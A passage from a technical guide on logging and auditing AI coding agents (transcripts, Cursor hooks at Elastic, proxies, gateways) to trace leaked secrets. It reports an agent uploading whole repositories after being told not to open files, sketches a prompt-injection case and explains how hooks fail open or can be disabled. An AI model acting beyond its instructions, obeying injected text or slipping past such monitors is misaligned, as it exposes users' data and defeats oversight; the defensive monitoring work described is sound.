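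Other logs do keep tool output, including Claude Code's transcripts and, according to *TraceLab*, Codex's. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot*, a guide to diagnosing Copilot sessions, describes another Copilot log, `events.jsonl`, whose completion records have a `result` field. GitHub's *streaming events* lists tool results among the events that Copilot's software development kit saves to disk. VS Code can also write debug logs with tool inputs and outputs, but only if someone turns them on before the session, according to VS Code's *Debug chat interactions*. Cursor's transcripts seem to resemble the ones Soei read. In *Accessing the Full Agent Transcript in Cursor*, a post on the company's forum, a user reports finding tool inputs in them but no outputs.

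In the example session, the API key from `settings.py` arrives as tool output, so it would not appear in such a transcript. The database password would appear once, in the agent's closing summary, but inside a URL, where a pattern for password assignments would probably miss it. Soei's scan could therefore find no secrets in the session even though two had reached the provider. The count of 1,326 is a poor measure of how often secrets passed through the agent.

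In 1,282 of the 1,326 matching records, the model itself wrote the matching text, in a message or a tool call. A model can repeat a real token only if the token is already in its context, so the provider has already received it. Some of the strings may be passwords that the model made up for a test, but the five recurring tokens were probably real exposures. The transcripts don't always show how a token first entered the conversation, because it may have arrived in tool output that they don't contain.

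### Proving which secret was sent

A ledger without content is safe to copy to a central server, but it's a poor record of a leak. Suppose the company learns that an attacker has one of the five tokens and wants to know which session exposed it. The ledger lists when the agent ran commands and, with the path table, which files it read or edited, but it has nothing that connects these events to the token. Khan and K S had to go back to the raw transcripts to count the distinct tokens.

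Each ledger entry records the position of its source line in the transcript, so an investigator can look the line up if the file still exists. The entry doesn't prove what the line originally contained, because Soei computes the hash after the filter has removed the content. Someone could replace the token in the transcript with harmless text, and the chain would still pass its check.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) sets out a stricter standard for agent logs. Each entry should tie together the agent's identity, the action's place in the session, and the inputs and outputs observed at the time, so that nobody can later deny or alter any of them. Soei's ledger covers the session and the order of actions but not their inputs and outputs.

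The full Soei design would add hashes of file contents. These could show which version of `settings.py` the agent read, if someone kept a copy to compare. They would not cover the error message from `migrate.py`, because the message is not a file. Hashing each detected password separately would be risky, because an attacker with the ledger could hash millions of common passwords and look for a match.

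The system in *aiAuthZ* encrypts the content of each decision and computes its chain from hashes of that content. When the retention period ends, it erases the encrypted content and records the erasure. The chain stays valid because the hashes remain. *Agent Flight Recorder* describes a design that also encrypts content by default and can disclose a single event to an auditor without revealing the others.

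This is probably the better choice for investigating leaks. A team could keep encrypted tool output for, say, 90 days and the bare chain for years. Somebody has to guard the key, because a thief who got both the key and the store would have every secret in it. But a team that keeps no content may have to replace every credential the agent could have reached, because it can't rule any of them out.

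### Linking sessions across tools

A secret can also move from one session to another through a file. One session might write a key into a configuration file, and a second might read the file a week later and send the key to the provider again. Khan and K S looked for files that one session had last written and another then read. They found 292 cases, which linked 24 pairs of sessions, with a median gap of 8.8 days. A simpler rule, which links two sessions if one starts within ten minutes of the other's end, found only 6 of the 24 pairs. The method compares file paths, not contents, so it may produce false links when something other than a recorded session has overwritten the file between the write and the read.

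Soei's prototype can follow files only between Copilot sessions, but many developers use several agents. In *Tracing the Messy Middle*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a common record format for work across agents, called a runtime transaction schema. For each request to a model, it records the session, the task, the developer under a pseudonym, the model requested and the model that answered, token counts, cost and status. A task, such as fixing one bug, can span several sessions and several agents. The observability systems they examined do not record a session identifier that works across tools by default, so an investigator following a developer from Claude Code to Cursor has to reconstruct the link between sessions.

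Their prototype, Agent Token Manager, runs on the developer's machine and combines transcripts read from disk with a log of requests that pass through a local gateway when an agent signs in with an API key. Over 93 days it covered 51 sessions and 6,775 requests from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenClaw. The gateway logged only 91 of these requests. The other 98.7 per cent came from agents signed in through a subscription, which bypassed the gateway, so only the transcripts recorded them. That percentage depends on how this small group signed in, and it would be very different at a company that issued API keys to everyone.

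The transcripts also recorded the wrong model in a controlled test of 60 requests. Claude Code's transcript showed Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the gateway had sent every request to MiniMax-M2.7, a model from another company. If those requests had carried the database password, an investigator with only the transcript would have contacted the wrong provider. The gateway's log showed the right company but not which session the requests came from.

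Gateway records and transcript entries are hard to combine because they share no request identifier. Agent Token Manager matches them when their times are close and their model names and token counts agree. In the test of 60 requests, the transcript gave a different model name from that of the model that answered, so matching would have to use the name the agent originally requested, which the schema also records. Hou and colleagues have not measured how often the matching goes wrong, and they say nobody should rely on merged records until someone has.

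The schema has no field for the text of prompts or tool output, so, like Soei's ledger, it is of limited use to a team that needs to know which secret was sent. It was designed to help teams reduce cost and failed work, but Hou and colleagues worry that managers could use it to rank developers. They propose that developers opt in and that published figures not identify anyone. A leak investigation usually has to identify a specific session, so a security team that adopted the schema would need separate rules for when it may do that.

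## Logging through hooks: Elastic's deployment on 1,100 machines

An organisation that does not want to rely on an agent's transcripts can use hooks to make the agent report each action to a program the organisation controls. Elastic, a company that sells search and security software, began doing this in May 2026 for its developers who use Cursor. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes the design, the mistakes and the results. All the figures come from Elastic, which has a commercial interest in the account because its products carry and store the log.

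The project began because software that monitors laptops for attacks can't tell a coding agent's commands from the developer's, since both run under the developer's account. A hook fires only when the agent acts, so it identifies the agent as the source of every command the agent requests through its tools.

### What passes between Cursor and a hook

When the agent reaches a point that has a hook, Cursor starts the hook script and sends it a description of the event in JSON. In the example session, the script would receive something like this before the agent runs `migrate.py`:

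```
{
  "hook_event_name": "beforeShellExecution",
  "command": "python migrate.py",
  "cwd": "/home/dev/shop"
}
```

For some events, Cursor then waits for an answer. The answer `{"permission": "allow"}` lets the command run, `deny` stops it, and `ask` makes Cursor request the developer's confirmation. A script that handles such an event is a blocking hook, even if it never refuses anything. For other events the script can only observe or add information. Cursor's *Hooks*, the current reference, lists 21 events. Some of them concern MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which an agent calls tools that other programs offer, such as an issue tracker or a database. These five matter most for secrets:

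| Event | What the script receives | What the script can do |
|---|---|---|
| `beforeReadFile` | path and full contents of the file | allow or deny |
| `beforeShellExecution` | command and working directory | allow, deny or ask |
| `beforeMCPExecution` | tool, arguments and server | allow, deny or ask |
| `afterShellExecution` | command and its full output | observe |
| `postToolUse` | tool, arguments and result | add text for the model; replace the result of an MCP tool |

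A `beforeReadFile` hook could find the API key in `settings.py` and block the read. The database password is harder to keep from the model because it first appears in the output of a shell command, and Cursor documents no hook that can change such output before the model receives it. A hook could only stop `migrate.py` from running or raise an alarm afterwards. GitHub's *cli hooks reference* lists a `postToolUse` hook for Copilot's command-line agent that can replace a tool's result, but only if the tool succeeded and only through the software development kit.

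Cursor has not always enforced all three answers. In the company's forum thread *The cursor hooks did not execute as expected*, a reply says that only `deny` has any effect and calls this a known bug. According to the reference, Cursor still does not enforce `ask` in its general `preToolUse` event and treats it as `deny` when a subagent starts. A team that relies on `ask` should test it on the version its developers run.

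### Approve first, log second

Elastic wanted only to record what agents did, because it expected developers to uninstall anything that slowed them down. It still registered four blocking events, for shell commands, MCP calls, file reads and subagent starts. According to Elastic, `beforeReadFile` was the only event Cursor offered for file reads, so a team that wanted to log reads had to make Cursor pause before each one. According to Cursor's current reference, `postToolUse` also fires for reads, so a team starting now could log them afterwards if it doesn't need to block any.

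Elastic's collector is a Bash script of about 280 lines. On each event it does the following:

1. It reads the event and, if Cursor is waiting for an answer, prints `allow` immediately.
2. It uses environment variables to work out whether the event came from Cursor's editor, its command-line version or a remote session.
3. It copies the fields that people will search for, such as tool name, command, file path and MCP server, to the top level of a log entry. It keeps the original event in a field named `raw`.
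4. It appends the entry as one line to that day's log file, which only its owner can read, and deletes files older than 30 days.

Elastic Agent, a program that already ran on the company's machines, then sends each new line to Elasticsearch, the company's search database.

Elastic added the third step after using a first version that logged only the user's identity and the raw event. A shell command could be in `raw.command` for one type of event and in `raw.tool_input.command` for another, so every search had to allow for both. The raw event was still useful because Cursor often changes what it sends, and `raw` captured new fields before anyone updated the script.

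Approving first keeps logging faults from interrupting the developer. If the disk is full, Elastic loses a log line and the agent carries on. But approving first may not save much time, because Cursor also interprets the script's exit code, where 2 means "block", and so presumably waits for the script to finish before acting.

Elastic's script can approve a command and crash before logging it, and an investigator may then conclude that the command never ran. The other events offer a partial check, because a successful shell command should produce three entries: one before it, one after it and a general one for the tool. If one is missing, the script probably failed. Logging before approval gives a stronger record. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026) presents a research system for Claude Code and Codex that writes its decision to disk before it permits an action. When Zhou made the log file read-only, the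 hook refused the action. Every permitted action on the paths that such a hook covers therefore has an entry.

Elastic's script automatically answers `allow`, but according to the forum reply, this does not override Cursor's normal permission prompts, because Cursor keeps hooks and its own approval system separate. Otherwise, the script would have switched those prompts off on every machine. In *Support authoritative `allow`, `deny`, and `ask` verdicts from hooks*, another user, ragnoroct, asks Cursor to make all three answers binding. If Cursor did so without a separate setting, a script written only to observe could start approving dangerous commands. Claude Code has a safer option for hooks that only record. According to Anthropic, a hook that exits normally and prints nothing makes no decision, and the usual permission rules apply.

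### Silent failures in the rollout

Elastic tested the script on one laptop for about six weeks and then installed it across the company with device management software. Elastic lost the most time to two faults, neither of which produced an obvious error.

The first was a space in a path. On macOS, Cursor's system-wide hook settings are in `/Library/Application Support/Cursor/`, so that seems a natural place for the script too. Cursor split the command at the space, and the script never ran. Elastic moved it to a path without spaces.

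The second problem was that Cursor read its hook settings only at startup. Elastic's management software reported success on every machine, but Elasticsearch received nothing because the developers had not restarted Cursor. Elastic then changed the installer to detect a running copy of Cursor and ask the developer to restart it. Cursor's reference now says that the program reloads these settings whenever the file changes, and suggests a restart if that fails. A successful installation doesn't prove that a machine is recording. Elastic suggests running the agent once and checking the log for a new line.

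The Linux workstations had no device management, so Elastic delivered the hook script through Cursor's enterprise console. The console can send a hook command to every enrolled client, but not the script that the command runs. Elastic therefore packed a compressed copy of the script into the command, along with the script's SHA-256 hash. On each event, the command checks the installed script against the hash, installs the packed copy if the script is missing or out of date, and runs it. Anyone who takes over the console account can therefore run code on every enrolled machine.

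### What 13 million events contain

In the first two months, the system logged over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users, or roughly 200 events per machine per day. Almost a fifth of the events came from Cursor's command-line version, a larger share than Elastic had expected from the number of installations.

The number of tool calls is probably well below the 13 million in the post's title, because a successful shell command in Cursor fires three of the events Elastic registered and a file read fires two. Elastic also logs the start and end of sessions.

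File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one, but the published query counts log entries, so the ratio for actual calls may differ. For example, if each read left two entries and each command three, the ratio for calls would be six to one. In *TraceLab*'s Claude Code and Codex logs, by contrast, running commands was the most common action. Codex presumably reads many files with shell commands, since none of its three most used tools is a file-reading tool, and this may explain part of the difference.

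Elastic's example query for credential files searches the file path field for names such as `.env` and `*.pem`. It misses an agent that runs `cat .env`, because the file name is then recorded in the command field. Even so, the query returns many results, because agents often read `.env` files for connection settings. Elastic recommends learning what is normal for each machine. If a machine usually has four such reads a day, twenty in an hour of files outside the current project are worth investigating.

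The most useful result may be the inventory of MCP servers. Elastic had previously known only about the servers that people remembered to mention. The log contained more than 300, and 86 per cent had only one or two users. Any of these servers may belong to another company that receives data from the agent. The count may be somewhat high. Cursor identifies a server by the name in the developer's own settings, and if Elastic's script uses that name, a server that two developers name differently would be counted twice.

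### The cost of a pause and the cost of a question

A hook that takes 50 milliseconds and runs once for each of 400 tool calls would add 20 seconds to a session. Requiring the developer to approve 20 actions, at 10 seconds each, would add 200 seconds, and far more if the developer is away from the computer.

A session with 400 tool calls is unusually long. In the *TraceLab* data, the median session had 25 calls and one in ten had more than 176. The 50-millisecond hook would add little more than a second to the median session.

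Real hooks can take longer than 50 milliseconds. Zhou measured a median of 230 milliseconds for CATP's hook on Claude Code. Starting the program with no policy to apply took about 145 milliseconds, and checking the policy and writing the record safely to disk added about 85. At 230 milliseconds each, 400 calls would add 92 seconds. A small Bash script like Elastic's probably starts faster, but it runs up to three times per action, and Elastic has published no timings.

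Sometimes the script causes little of the delay. A bug report on Cursor's forum, *Hook execution reports 8+ seconds delay despite actual execution taking only 5ms*, describes a logging script that finished in 5 milliseconds, while Cursor reported that the hook took almost 7.5 seconds. In a later release of its command-line agent, Cursor (2026) began running hooks in parallel and promised a 10- to 20-fold speed-up for people with several scripts.

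*TraceLab* uses logs of about 253,000 Codex tool calls to compare each call's total time with the time the tool itself ran. The median difference was 0.13 seconds, but for one call in a hundred it was 10 seconds or more. The researchers suspect that these long waits were for human approval, but they did not test this.

Claude Code can avoid the wait. A hook with the setting `async` runs in the background while the agent continues, so it can record actions but can't stop them. Entries are occasionally lost because Claude Code kills any background hook still running at the end of a non-interactive run, such as one started by a script. A hook that runs when a session ends also has only 1.5 seconds by default, which may be too short to copy a large transcript to a server.

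### Whether questions prevent anything

The time would be well spent if developers caught dangerous commands, but they seem to miss most of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore arranged an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one permission prompt partway through a coding session displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

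An automatic classifier, a model that judges each action, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to justify making that classifier the default, so it had a stake in the result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and developers may be more careful with their own projects. But the decline over a session is hard to explain that way, and suggests that each extra question makes later ones less effective.

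A hook applies its rule consistently, but the rule can be wrong. *YUL* (2026), a paper on supply chain security for coding agents, notes that if the hook's message explains what to do instead, the model can retry with a corrected call, so a mistaken refusal may add only one more request. A mistaken refusal is much more disruptive if no permitted alternative exists. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to run `migrate.py` may make many requests based on guesses.

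After Anthropic's classifier refuses three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer. At one customer, Gusto, about 10 per cent of sessions included at least one refusal. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier works without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure does not separate refusals of dangerous commands from refusals of harmless ones. Working out how much the classifier slows legitimate work would require the rate of mistaken refusals.

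### When the hook itself fails

A hook can crash, time out or fail to start. By default, both Cursor and Claude Code usually fail open:

| What happens | Cursor | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Script exits with code 2 | blocks the action | blocks the action |
| Script exits with code 1 | lets the action proceed | lets it proceed, unless the script also printed a valid refusal |
| Script times out | lets the action proceed | lets the normal permission rules decide |
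| Setting that makes failures block | `failClosed: true` | `onFailure: "block"`, from version 2.1.295 |

People who write blocking hooks can easily overlook the second row. Exit code 1 usually signals failure on Unix systems, but if a script uses it to refuse a command, the command may still run. A mistyped path has the same effect. Anthropic advises people who set up a policy hook to watch for an error notice on its first run, because a broken hook may let every command through unchecked.

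If Elastic had set its hooks to fail closed, so that a broken hook blocks the agent's action, the space in the path would probably have stopped every shell command on every Mac that received the faulty settings. Failing open is clearly right for a hook that only records, since a missing log line does less harm than stalling agents across the company. Failing closed suits a narrow rule that protects something valuable, such as a production database, where wrongly blocking a few actions does less harm than wrongly allowing one.

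The default has exceptions that can affect a recorder. On Windows machines without Git Bash, a program that runs Unix-style scripts, a failing Claude Code hook can block the tool call even though nobody asked for that. Claude Code also blocks the call if a hook prints an approval and then starts a background upload whose output still goes to Claude Code. A developer who adds such an upload to a recorder could accidentally stop the agent's work.

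Logging can also break a separate blocking hook. While testing CATP with Codex, Zhou put a logging wrapper around the hook. The wrapper held the hook's output until the hook had finished, but by then Codex was no longer reading it, so the refusal had no effect. Passing the output along as it appeared solved the problem.

Elastic recommends measuring failures even when a hook fails open, and used `postToolUseFailure` events to notice malfunctioning hooks after Cursor updates. According to Cursor's documentation, that event fires when a tool fails or is refused, so it may not fire when only the logging script crashes. Comparing the paired entries for each command is probably a better way to detect hook failures.

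### What the log misses

For the example session, Elastic's log would contain the read of `settings.py` and the command that ran `migrate.py`. Like other records of tool calls, it would not show that the script itself read `.env`, so the search for credential files would return nothing.

Elastic chose not to log file contents, prompts or model replies, so the log can't show that the API key or the password entered the conversation. Without prompts, the log alone can't show whether an agent was misled or careless. Elastic also attributes the missing prompts to the events that Cursor exposes, but the current reference includes events for the developer's prompt, the agent's reply and its reasoning, so a team could record all three.

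Cursor also reads files to suggest code while the developer types. These reads have their own hook event, which Elastic's published settings do not register. When Cursor runs an agent in its own cloud, the agent sometimes starts by exploring the project in a read-only environment, where hooks don't run. This stage consists mostly of reads, so teams that use cloud agents heavily could have a large gap in their logs.

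The hooks also miss developers who sign in to Cursor with a private account on Elastic's Linux workstations, because those machines receive the hooks through the company's Cursor account. On the Macs, the hook settings are in a system-wide file, which probably applies whichever account the developer uses.

Elastic accepts that a developer with administrator rights can defeat the log. If a machine stays active but its hook events stop, Elastic treats that as a warning to investigate. It suggests comparing the log with a separate inventory of machines that have Cursor installed. Claude Code makes hooks harder to remove casually, because developers can't use their own settings to turn off hooks that an administrator installed through managed settings.

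### Privacy for the developers

A log of every command and file path shows when people work, what they work on and how often they make mistakes. Elastic compares it to a log of the internet addresses that each employee's machine looks up, which is useful in aggregate but sensitive for any one person. As precautions, Elastic limited full access to the small team that runs the system, collected metadata instead of content, and published an internal page before the rollout explaining what the system collects, who can search it and why. By the company's own account, employees asked about details afterwards but did not object to the idea itself.

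Anyone who copies this design needs to check the promise that it collects only metadata. Elastic says that the script does not log file contents, but also that `raw` holds the original event. Cursor's `beforeReadFile` event contains the whole file, its `afterShellExecution` event contains the command's full output, and its `afterFileEdit` event contains the changed text. Elastic describes `raw` as abridged in its example but does not explain in the post what the script removes. If a script stored these events unchanged, the central log would hold the API key and the database password from the example session. Elastic also deliberately logs command lines, which can contain passwords.

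The access rule is worth testing in a similar way. Elastic's published role hides all fields whose names begin with `ai_hooks` from the general security staff, but the published collection settings copy each log line into those fields from another field, `message`. Unless something later deletes the original, people with the restricted role may still be able to read the entire line in `message`.

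Elastic's security dashboard also shows each user's activity. An investigator may need that view, but a manager could use it to compare developers, a use that worried Hou and colleagues. Restricting access helps only while the team that runs the system refuses managers' requests to see it for that purpose, so the published notice should explicitly rule out that use. The notice should also state how long the central copy is kept. Elastic deletes the files on laptops after 30 days but mentions no limit for the copy in Elasticsearch.

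### Gryph, a local alternative

SafeDep's Gryph does much the same job as Elastic's script but keeps the record on the developer's machine. It is open source and installs hooks for Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and several other agents, so a developer who switches between them has one log to search. It stores events in an SQLite database and, before saving captured content, removes secrets it recognises. It can also show the changes an agent made to a file, which Elastic's metadata can't. In one sample session, Gryph recorded 111 files read, 73 files written and 51 commands.

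SafeDep argues that sending every action to a central service would create the kind of exposure the log is supposed to reveal. This is a good reason to choose Gryph for an individual developer or a small team that mainly wants to understand what its agents did. A company that needs a copy off the laptop can export Gryph's events to a central system, but if it does this regularly, it takes on the same duties to its developers as Elastic has.

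## Recording the network traffic: intercepting proxies and model gateways

Transcripts, telemetry and hooks all depend on the agent program to report what it does. A network recorder can capture the requests themselves, including data that the program sends without logging it. Agents encrypt their requests with TLS, the standard protocol for secure web connections, so an ordinary network monitor shows little more than the destination. To read the contents, an organisation can intercept the connection with a proxy or configure the agent to send its model requests to a gateway.

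### Opening the encrypted connection

Under TLS, a server proves its identity with a certificate signed by an authority that the client trusts. McCanna, in *Inspecting Claude Code’s Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*, explains how the open-source tool mitmproxy reads such a connection:

1. The agent connects to the proxy instead of the provider.
2. The proxy creates a certificate in the provider's name and signs it with its own authority.
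3. The agent accepts the certificate because someone has configured it to trust that authority.
4. The proxy decrypts the request, records it and forwards it over a second encrypted connection to the provider. The reply comes back the same way.

The provider doesn't have to cooperate, since it sees an ordinary connection from the proxy.

McCanna uses environment variables to limit the interception to Claude Code. `HTTPS_PROXY` sends its traffic through the proxy, and `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` makes Node.js programs also trust the proxy's certificate authority. This is safer than making the whole machine trust that authority, because anyone who stole its signing key could then impersonate any website to most programs. But commands that the agent starts normally inherit its environment variables. A Python script might send its web requests to the proxy and then reject the certificate, because Python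 ignores `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS`, and this could make the developer's own tests fail.

### What a request looks like

Speedscale's *Peeking Under the Hood with Claude Code* prints parts of requests from version 2.0.75, captured in late December 2025 with a proxy that Speedscale makes. McCanna's capture is of a later version, 2.1.168. In both, Claude Code sends model requests to `api.anthropic.com/v1/messages` as JSON, with the conversation so far inside them. In the example session, request 6 would include a block like this, which follows the format in Speedscale's capture:

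```
{
  "role": "user",
  "content": [{
    "type": "tool_result",
    "tool_use_id": "toolu_01...",
    "is_error": true,
    "content": "cannot connect: postgres://shop:<password>@db/shop"
  }]
}
```

File contents and directory listings travel in the same kind of block. One listing in Speedscale's capture contains the developer's user name and the project's file names and sizes.

In captured traffic, an instruction from the main agent to a subagent can look like a rewrite of the developer's prompt. Speedscale also found a long, detailed instruction in a request that followed a one-sentence prompt, and concluded that Claude Code rewrites what the developer types. The main agent more likely wrote the instruction for a subagent, since telemetry in the same capture names a built-in subagent called Explore.

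### Seven agents in 2025

The broadest comparison is Pye's *What data do coding agents send, and where to?* Pye tested seven agents between July and September 2025 for Chaser Systems, which sells network firewalls. Each agent ran in a sandbox whose only route to the internet was through mitmproxy. Pye had found that some components ignored the agent's proxy settings, and this arrangement, called a transparent proxy, doesn't rely on them.

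Pye asked each agent to explore a small Python game, add a leaderboard using database credentials from a file called `.envrc`, commit the code, upload a test report to a public file-sharing site, and show the contents of an AWS credentials file. Where the agent allowed it, Pye repeated the tasks with telemetry off, on, and on but blocked at the proxy.

| Agent | Main address for prompts and tool output | Telemetry when switched on |
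|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1.0.85 | `api.anthropic.com` | `statsig.anthropic.com` and the error-reporting service Sentry; almost 1,000 requests |
| Codex CLI 0.9.0 | `api.openai.com` | no separate address |
| Gemini CLI 0.1.21 | `generativelanguage.googleapis.com` | `play.googleapis.com`; 8 requests |
| Copilot in VS Code 1.103.1 | `api.individual.githubcopilot.com` | four addresses; about 260 requests |
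| Cursor 1.5.9 | `api2.cursor.sh` | four addresses, including `api2.cursor.sh` itself |
| Junie in PyCharm | `api.jetbrains.ai` | `analytics.services.jetbrains.com`; 6 requests |
| Zed 0.201.6 | `cloud.zed.dev` | `api.zed.dev`; about 5 requests |

The telemetry that Pye could read consisted mostly of event names, identifiers, timings and token counts. Code and tool output went to the model addresses, so blocking telemetry does little to protect a team's secrets. Blocking caused no visible trouble where Pye tried it, although Gemini CLI made over a hundred extra attempts to send its telemetry. Switching telemetry off in the settings was less reliable, as Copilot still contacted three of its four telemetry addresses.

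Some agents also sent tool output in side requests, outside the main conversation. Claude Code sent shell commands and their output to a second, smaller model to extract file paths. Junie sent the agent's steps, including command output, to an OpenAI model to be summarised, even though Pye had selected Claude. In the example session, either agent might have sent the database password one extra time this way. Cursor uploaded project files to its servers to keep a synchronised copy, separately from the agent's tool calls.

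These results are out of date. Speedscale's capture, made about four months after Pye's test of Claude Code, shows detailed logs going to Datadog, a monitoring company that isn't on Pye's list. A firewall rule that blocked only the destinations on that list would have let these logs through.

### A second channel in Grok Build

A test from July 2026 shows why recording everything an agent sends is worthwhile. In *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, cereblab (2026) used mitmproxy to examine traffic from version 0.2.93 of xAI's command-line coding agent. Each test file contained a unique marker, so a marker in the traffic identified the file it came from.

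When Grok Build read a `.env` file containing a fake API key and password, both appeared unredacted in a request to the model and in a session archive prepared for upload to a storage address. In another test, cereblab told the agent to reply "OK" and not to open any files. Grok Build still uploaded the whole repository as a git bundle, a single file that holds the tracked files and their history. Cereblab extracted the bundle from the captured traffic and recovered a marker from a file the agent had been told not to open. The result was the same with a second repository.

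On a 12-gigabyte repository, the model requests totaled 192 kilobytes, while at least 5.1 gibibytes went to storage before cereblab stopped the capture. A hook on tool calls would probably have missed this upload, because it happened even when the agent had no reason to call a tool. A list of the files the agent read would also have been badly misleading about what was uploaded. Git history can hold a password deleted from the project years ago, so a developer who ran this version had to consider old credentials too.

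The evidence that xAI stored the data comes partly from outside the captured traffic, from a storage location named in the program and its metadata. The company's response also suggests that it stored the data. According to The Hacker News' *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Git Repositories to xAI Storage* (2026), xAI offered users a command to delete previously synced data, and Elon Musk promised to delete everything uploaded so far. Cereblab did not show that xAI trained on the data. The Hacker News also reports that cereblab found no repository bundles from Claude Code or Codex. Gemini sent none while idle, but a usage limit cut short its test on a realistic task.

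On 13 July the same version of Grok Build stopped uploading repositories because xAI had changed a setting on its server. Two days later, Willison (2026), in *15th July 2026*, found apparently disabled remnants of the upload code in the program's published source. A provider can therefore change what an installed program sends without updating it, so a single capture may be out of date the next day even if the version is still current.

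### A gateway as the model address

For a permanent record, a gateway is usually simpler than interception. Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to an LLM gateway* explains that an administrator or the developer sets the gateway's address in the variable `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`. Claude Code then connects to the gateway directly, so nobody has to forge a certificate. The gateway can forward the request with the organisation's key, which never has to be on a laptop.

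Coder, which sells development environments, includes such a gateway in a paid licence. Coder's *Audit AI sessions* describes how the gateway organises traffic. Each request and its reply form an interception. A thread starts with a person's prompt and includes the tool calls that follow. A session is a set of threads that share an identifier supplied by the agent. Claude Code and Codex supply one automatically, but other agents may not. The example session would be recorded as one session with one thread and 25 interceptions.

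All of the session's text passes through the gateway, but Coder stores only the last user prompt, the tool calls with their arguments, token counts and any model reasoning it receives. It discards the model's ordinary replies because, in its view, text alone can't affect other systems. It also discards tool results, because they can be very large and Coder considers them generally less useful for an audit. Coder plans to support storing tool results.

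Tool results are often the most important part for a leak investigation. Both exposed secrets in the example arrived in tool results, so Coder's log would normally contain neither, even though both went through the gateway. The password would appear only if the model repeated it in its reasoning or in a later tool call. An organisation choosing a gateway should send a dummy password through it in a tool result and then search the log for that password.

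### Who wrote a "user" message

Coder presents its threads as a way to distinguish what a person asked for from what the agent did on its own. It infers this from each message's role. The `user` role is for a person's prompt, `assistant` for the model's output and `system` for standing instructions. But Coder says that Claude Code and Codex also put system instructions in `user` messages. It therefore stores only the last prompt in a block of `user` messages, and says it can't be certain whether a person or an agent started a request.

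In the captures, as in Claude Code's transcripts, tool output has the role `user`, though its type distinguishes it from a prompt. The long instruction that Speedscale mistook for a rewritten prompt has no such label, so a gateway that judged by role would attribute to the developer text that a model had probably written. Anthropic also documents that if the server behind a gateway rejects system messages in the middle of a conversation, Claude Code resends their text in `user` messages.

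Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions to read `.env`, and the main agent passes them to a subagent. The instructions might then appear in the log as a human prompt. Coder doesn't keep tool results, including the contents of the web page, so an investigator would have no record of where the instructions came from.

A gateway could use identifiers, which are more reliable than roles, to separate a subagent's requests from the developer's own prompt. According to Anthropic, Claude Code puts an agent identifier in its request headers and has a further header for requests from an agent that another agent started. From version 2.1.273, an administrator can also have Claude Code send the gateway a random identifier for each prompt, though this is off by default for a custom address. These identifiers identify agents and prompts, so the organisation still needs its own credentials to identify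 the developer.

### Recording only destinations

Some systems avoid storing content by logging only connection details. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to audit what an AI coding agent* (2026) describes OpenShell, a sandbox that logs the destination, port, calling program and allow-or-deny decision for every attempted connection. NVIDIA promotes this as a complete map of the external services an agent tried to reach, but even a complete map would not show what the agent sent to them.

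In the example session, OpenShell's log would show a permitted connection to the provider whether or not the agent had sent any secrets. But if `migrate.py`, which connects to a database, had also sent the payment key to an unknown server, the log should list that server with Python as the calling program. A gateway for model requests would not record that connection.

Grok Build is a harder case because its model requests and most of the repository uploads that cereblab captured went to the same host, `cli-chat-proxy.grok.com`. A list of destinations would therefore not reveal those uploads. Counting bytes would help only if the count covered every process and destination. Cereblab at first measured the traffic of a single process, saw less than a megabyte and wrongly concluded that the large uploads had failed. A separate process had been sending the data, and some uploads went straight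 to Google's servers. Cereblab retracted the claim after capturing the traffic.

The three kinds of network record compare as follows for the example session:

| What happened | Full capture of model traffic | Coder's gateway log | Destination log |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key reached the provider | the key, in every request after the read | the read and its path | a connection to the provider |
| Password reached the provider | the password, in 20 requests and the closing reply | the command that ran `migrate.py` | a connection to the provider |
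| Script read the payment key | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Script connected to the database | nothing | nothing, unless Coder's separate firewall recorded it | the database server and the calling program |

With incremental sending, the password appears only once, and the recorder has to understand the persistent connection to find it.

A full capture is the best evidence of exposure among the records covered so far, because it can contain both the secret and the provider's response to the request that carried it. The recorder has to keep the request and response together. Cereblab's saved copy of one model request lacked the response status, so it could prove that Grok Build had sent the password but not that xAI had accepted it.

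### A store worth stealing

A gateway that keeps full requests collects source code and secrets from every developer in one place. Most of Claude Code's requests in Pye's study were between 200 and 300 kilobytes. At 250 kilobytes each, the 25 requests of the example session would take up about 6 megabytes, most of it repeated text. A gateway can save space by storing only what each request adds, but a thief could still find the password in the stored text.

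The log may also contain the credentials for the model account. McCanna warns that a capture of Claude Code's traffic includes an authorisation token in every model request, and that anyone who obtains the file can use the token at the owner's expense. A recorder should remove the header containing the token before writing anything to disk. The gateway also has to protect the provider key it uses for the whole organisation.

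Coder discards tool results, which makes its store less dangerous. A team that needs those results for investigations could encrypt them and delete them after a few months, as it could with a ledger built from transcripts.

### When the recorder breaks the agent

A gateway can stop an agent without going down completely. According to Anthropic, Claude Code stalls if a gateway holds back each reply until it is complete. If the gateway removes the small signals that keep a connection alive while the model is thinking, Claude Code may stop partway through.

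New versions of Claude Code add headers and fields to their requests, so a gateway that forwards only the ones its operator already knows will break new features. Anthropic advises operators to inspect requests without modifying them. Systems that rewrite requests to hide secrets, covered in a later section, conflict with this advice.

Pye needed a lot of trial and error to get the agents to trust the proxy's certificate. Cursor worked only after Pye turned off two of its connection methods, so Pye did not observe Cursor as most people run it. Even then, Cursor sent its data in a binary format that Pye's script could only partly decode. A program can also block interception by accepting only certificates specified in advance, a practice called pinning. Cereblab found that Grok Build did not pin certificates.

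### Traffic that takes another route

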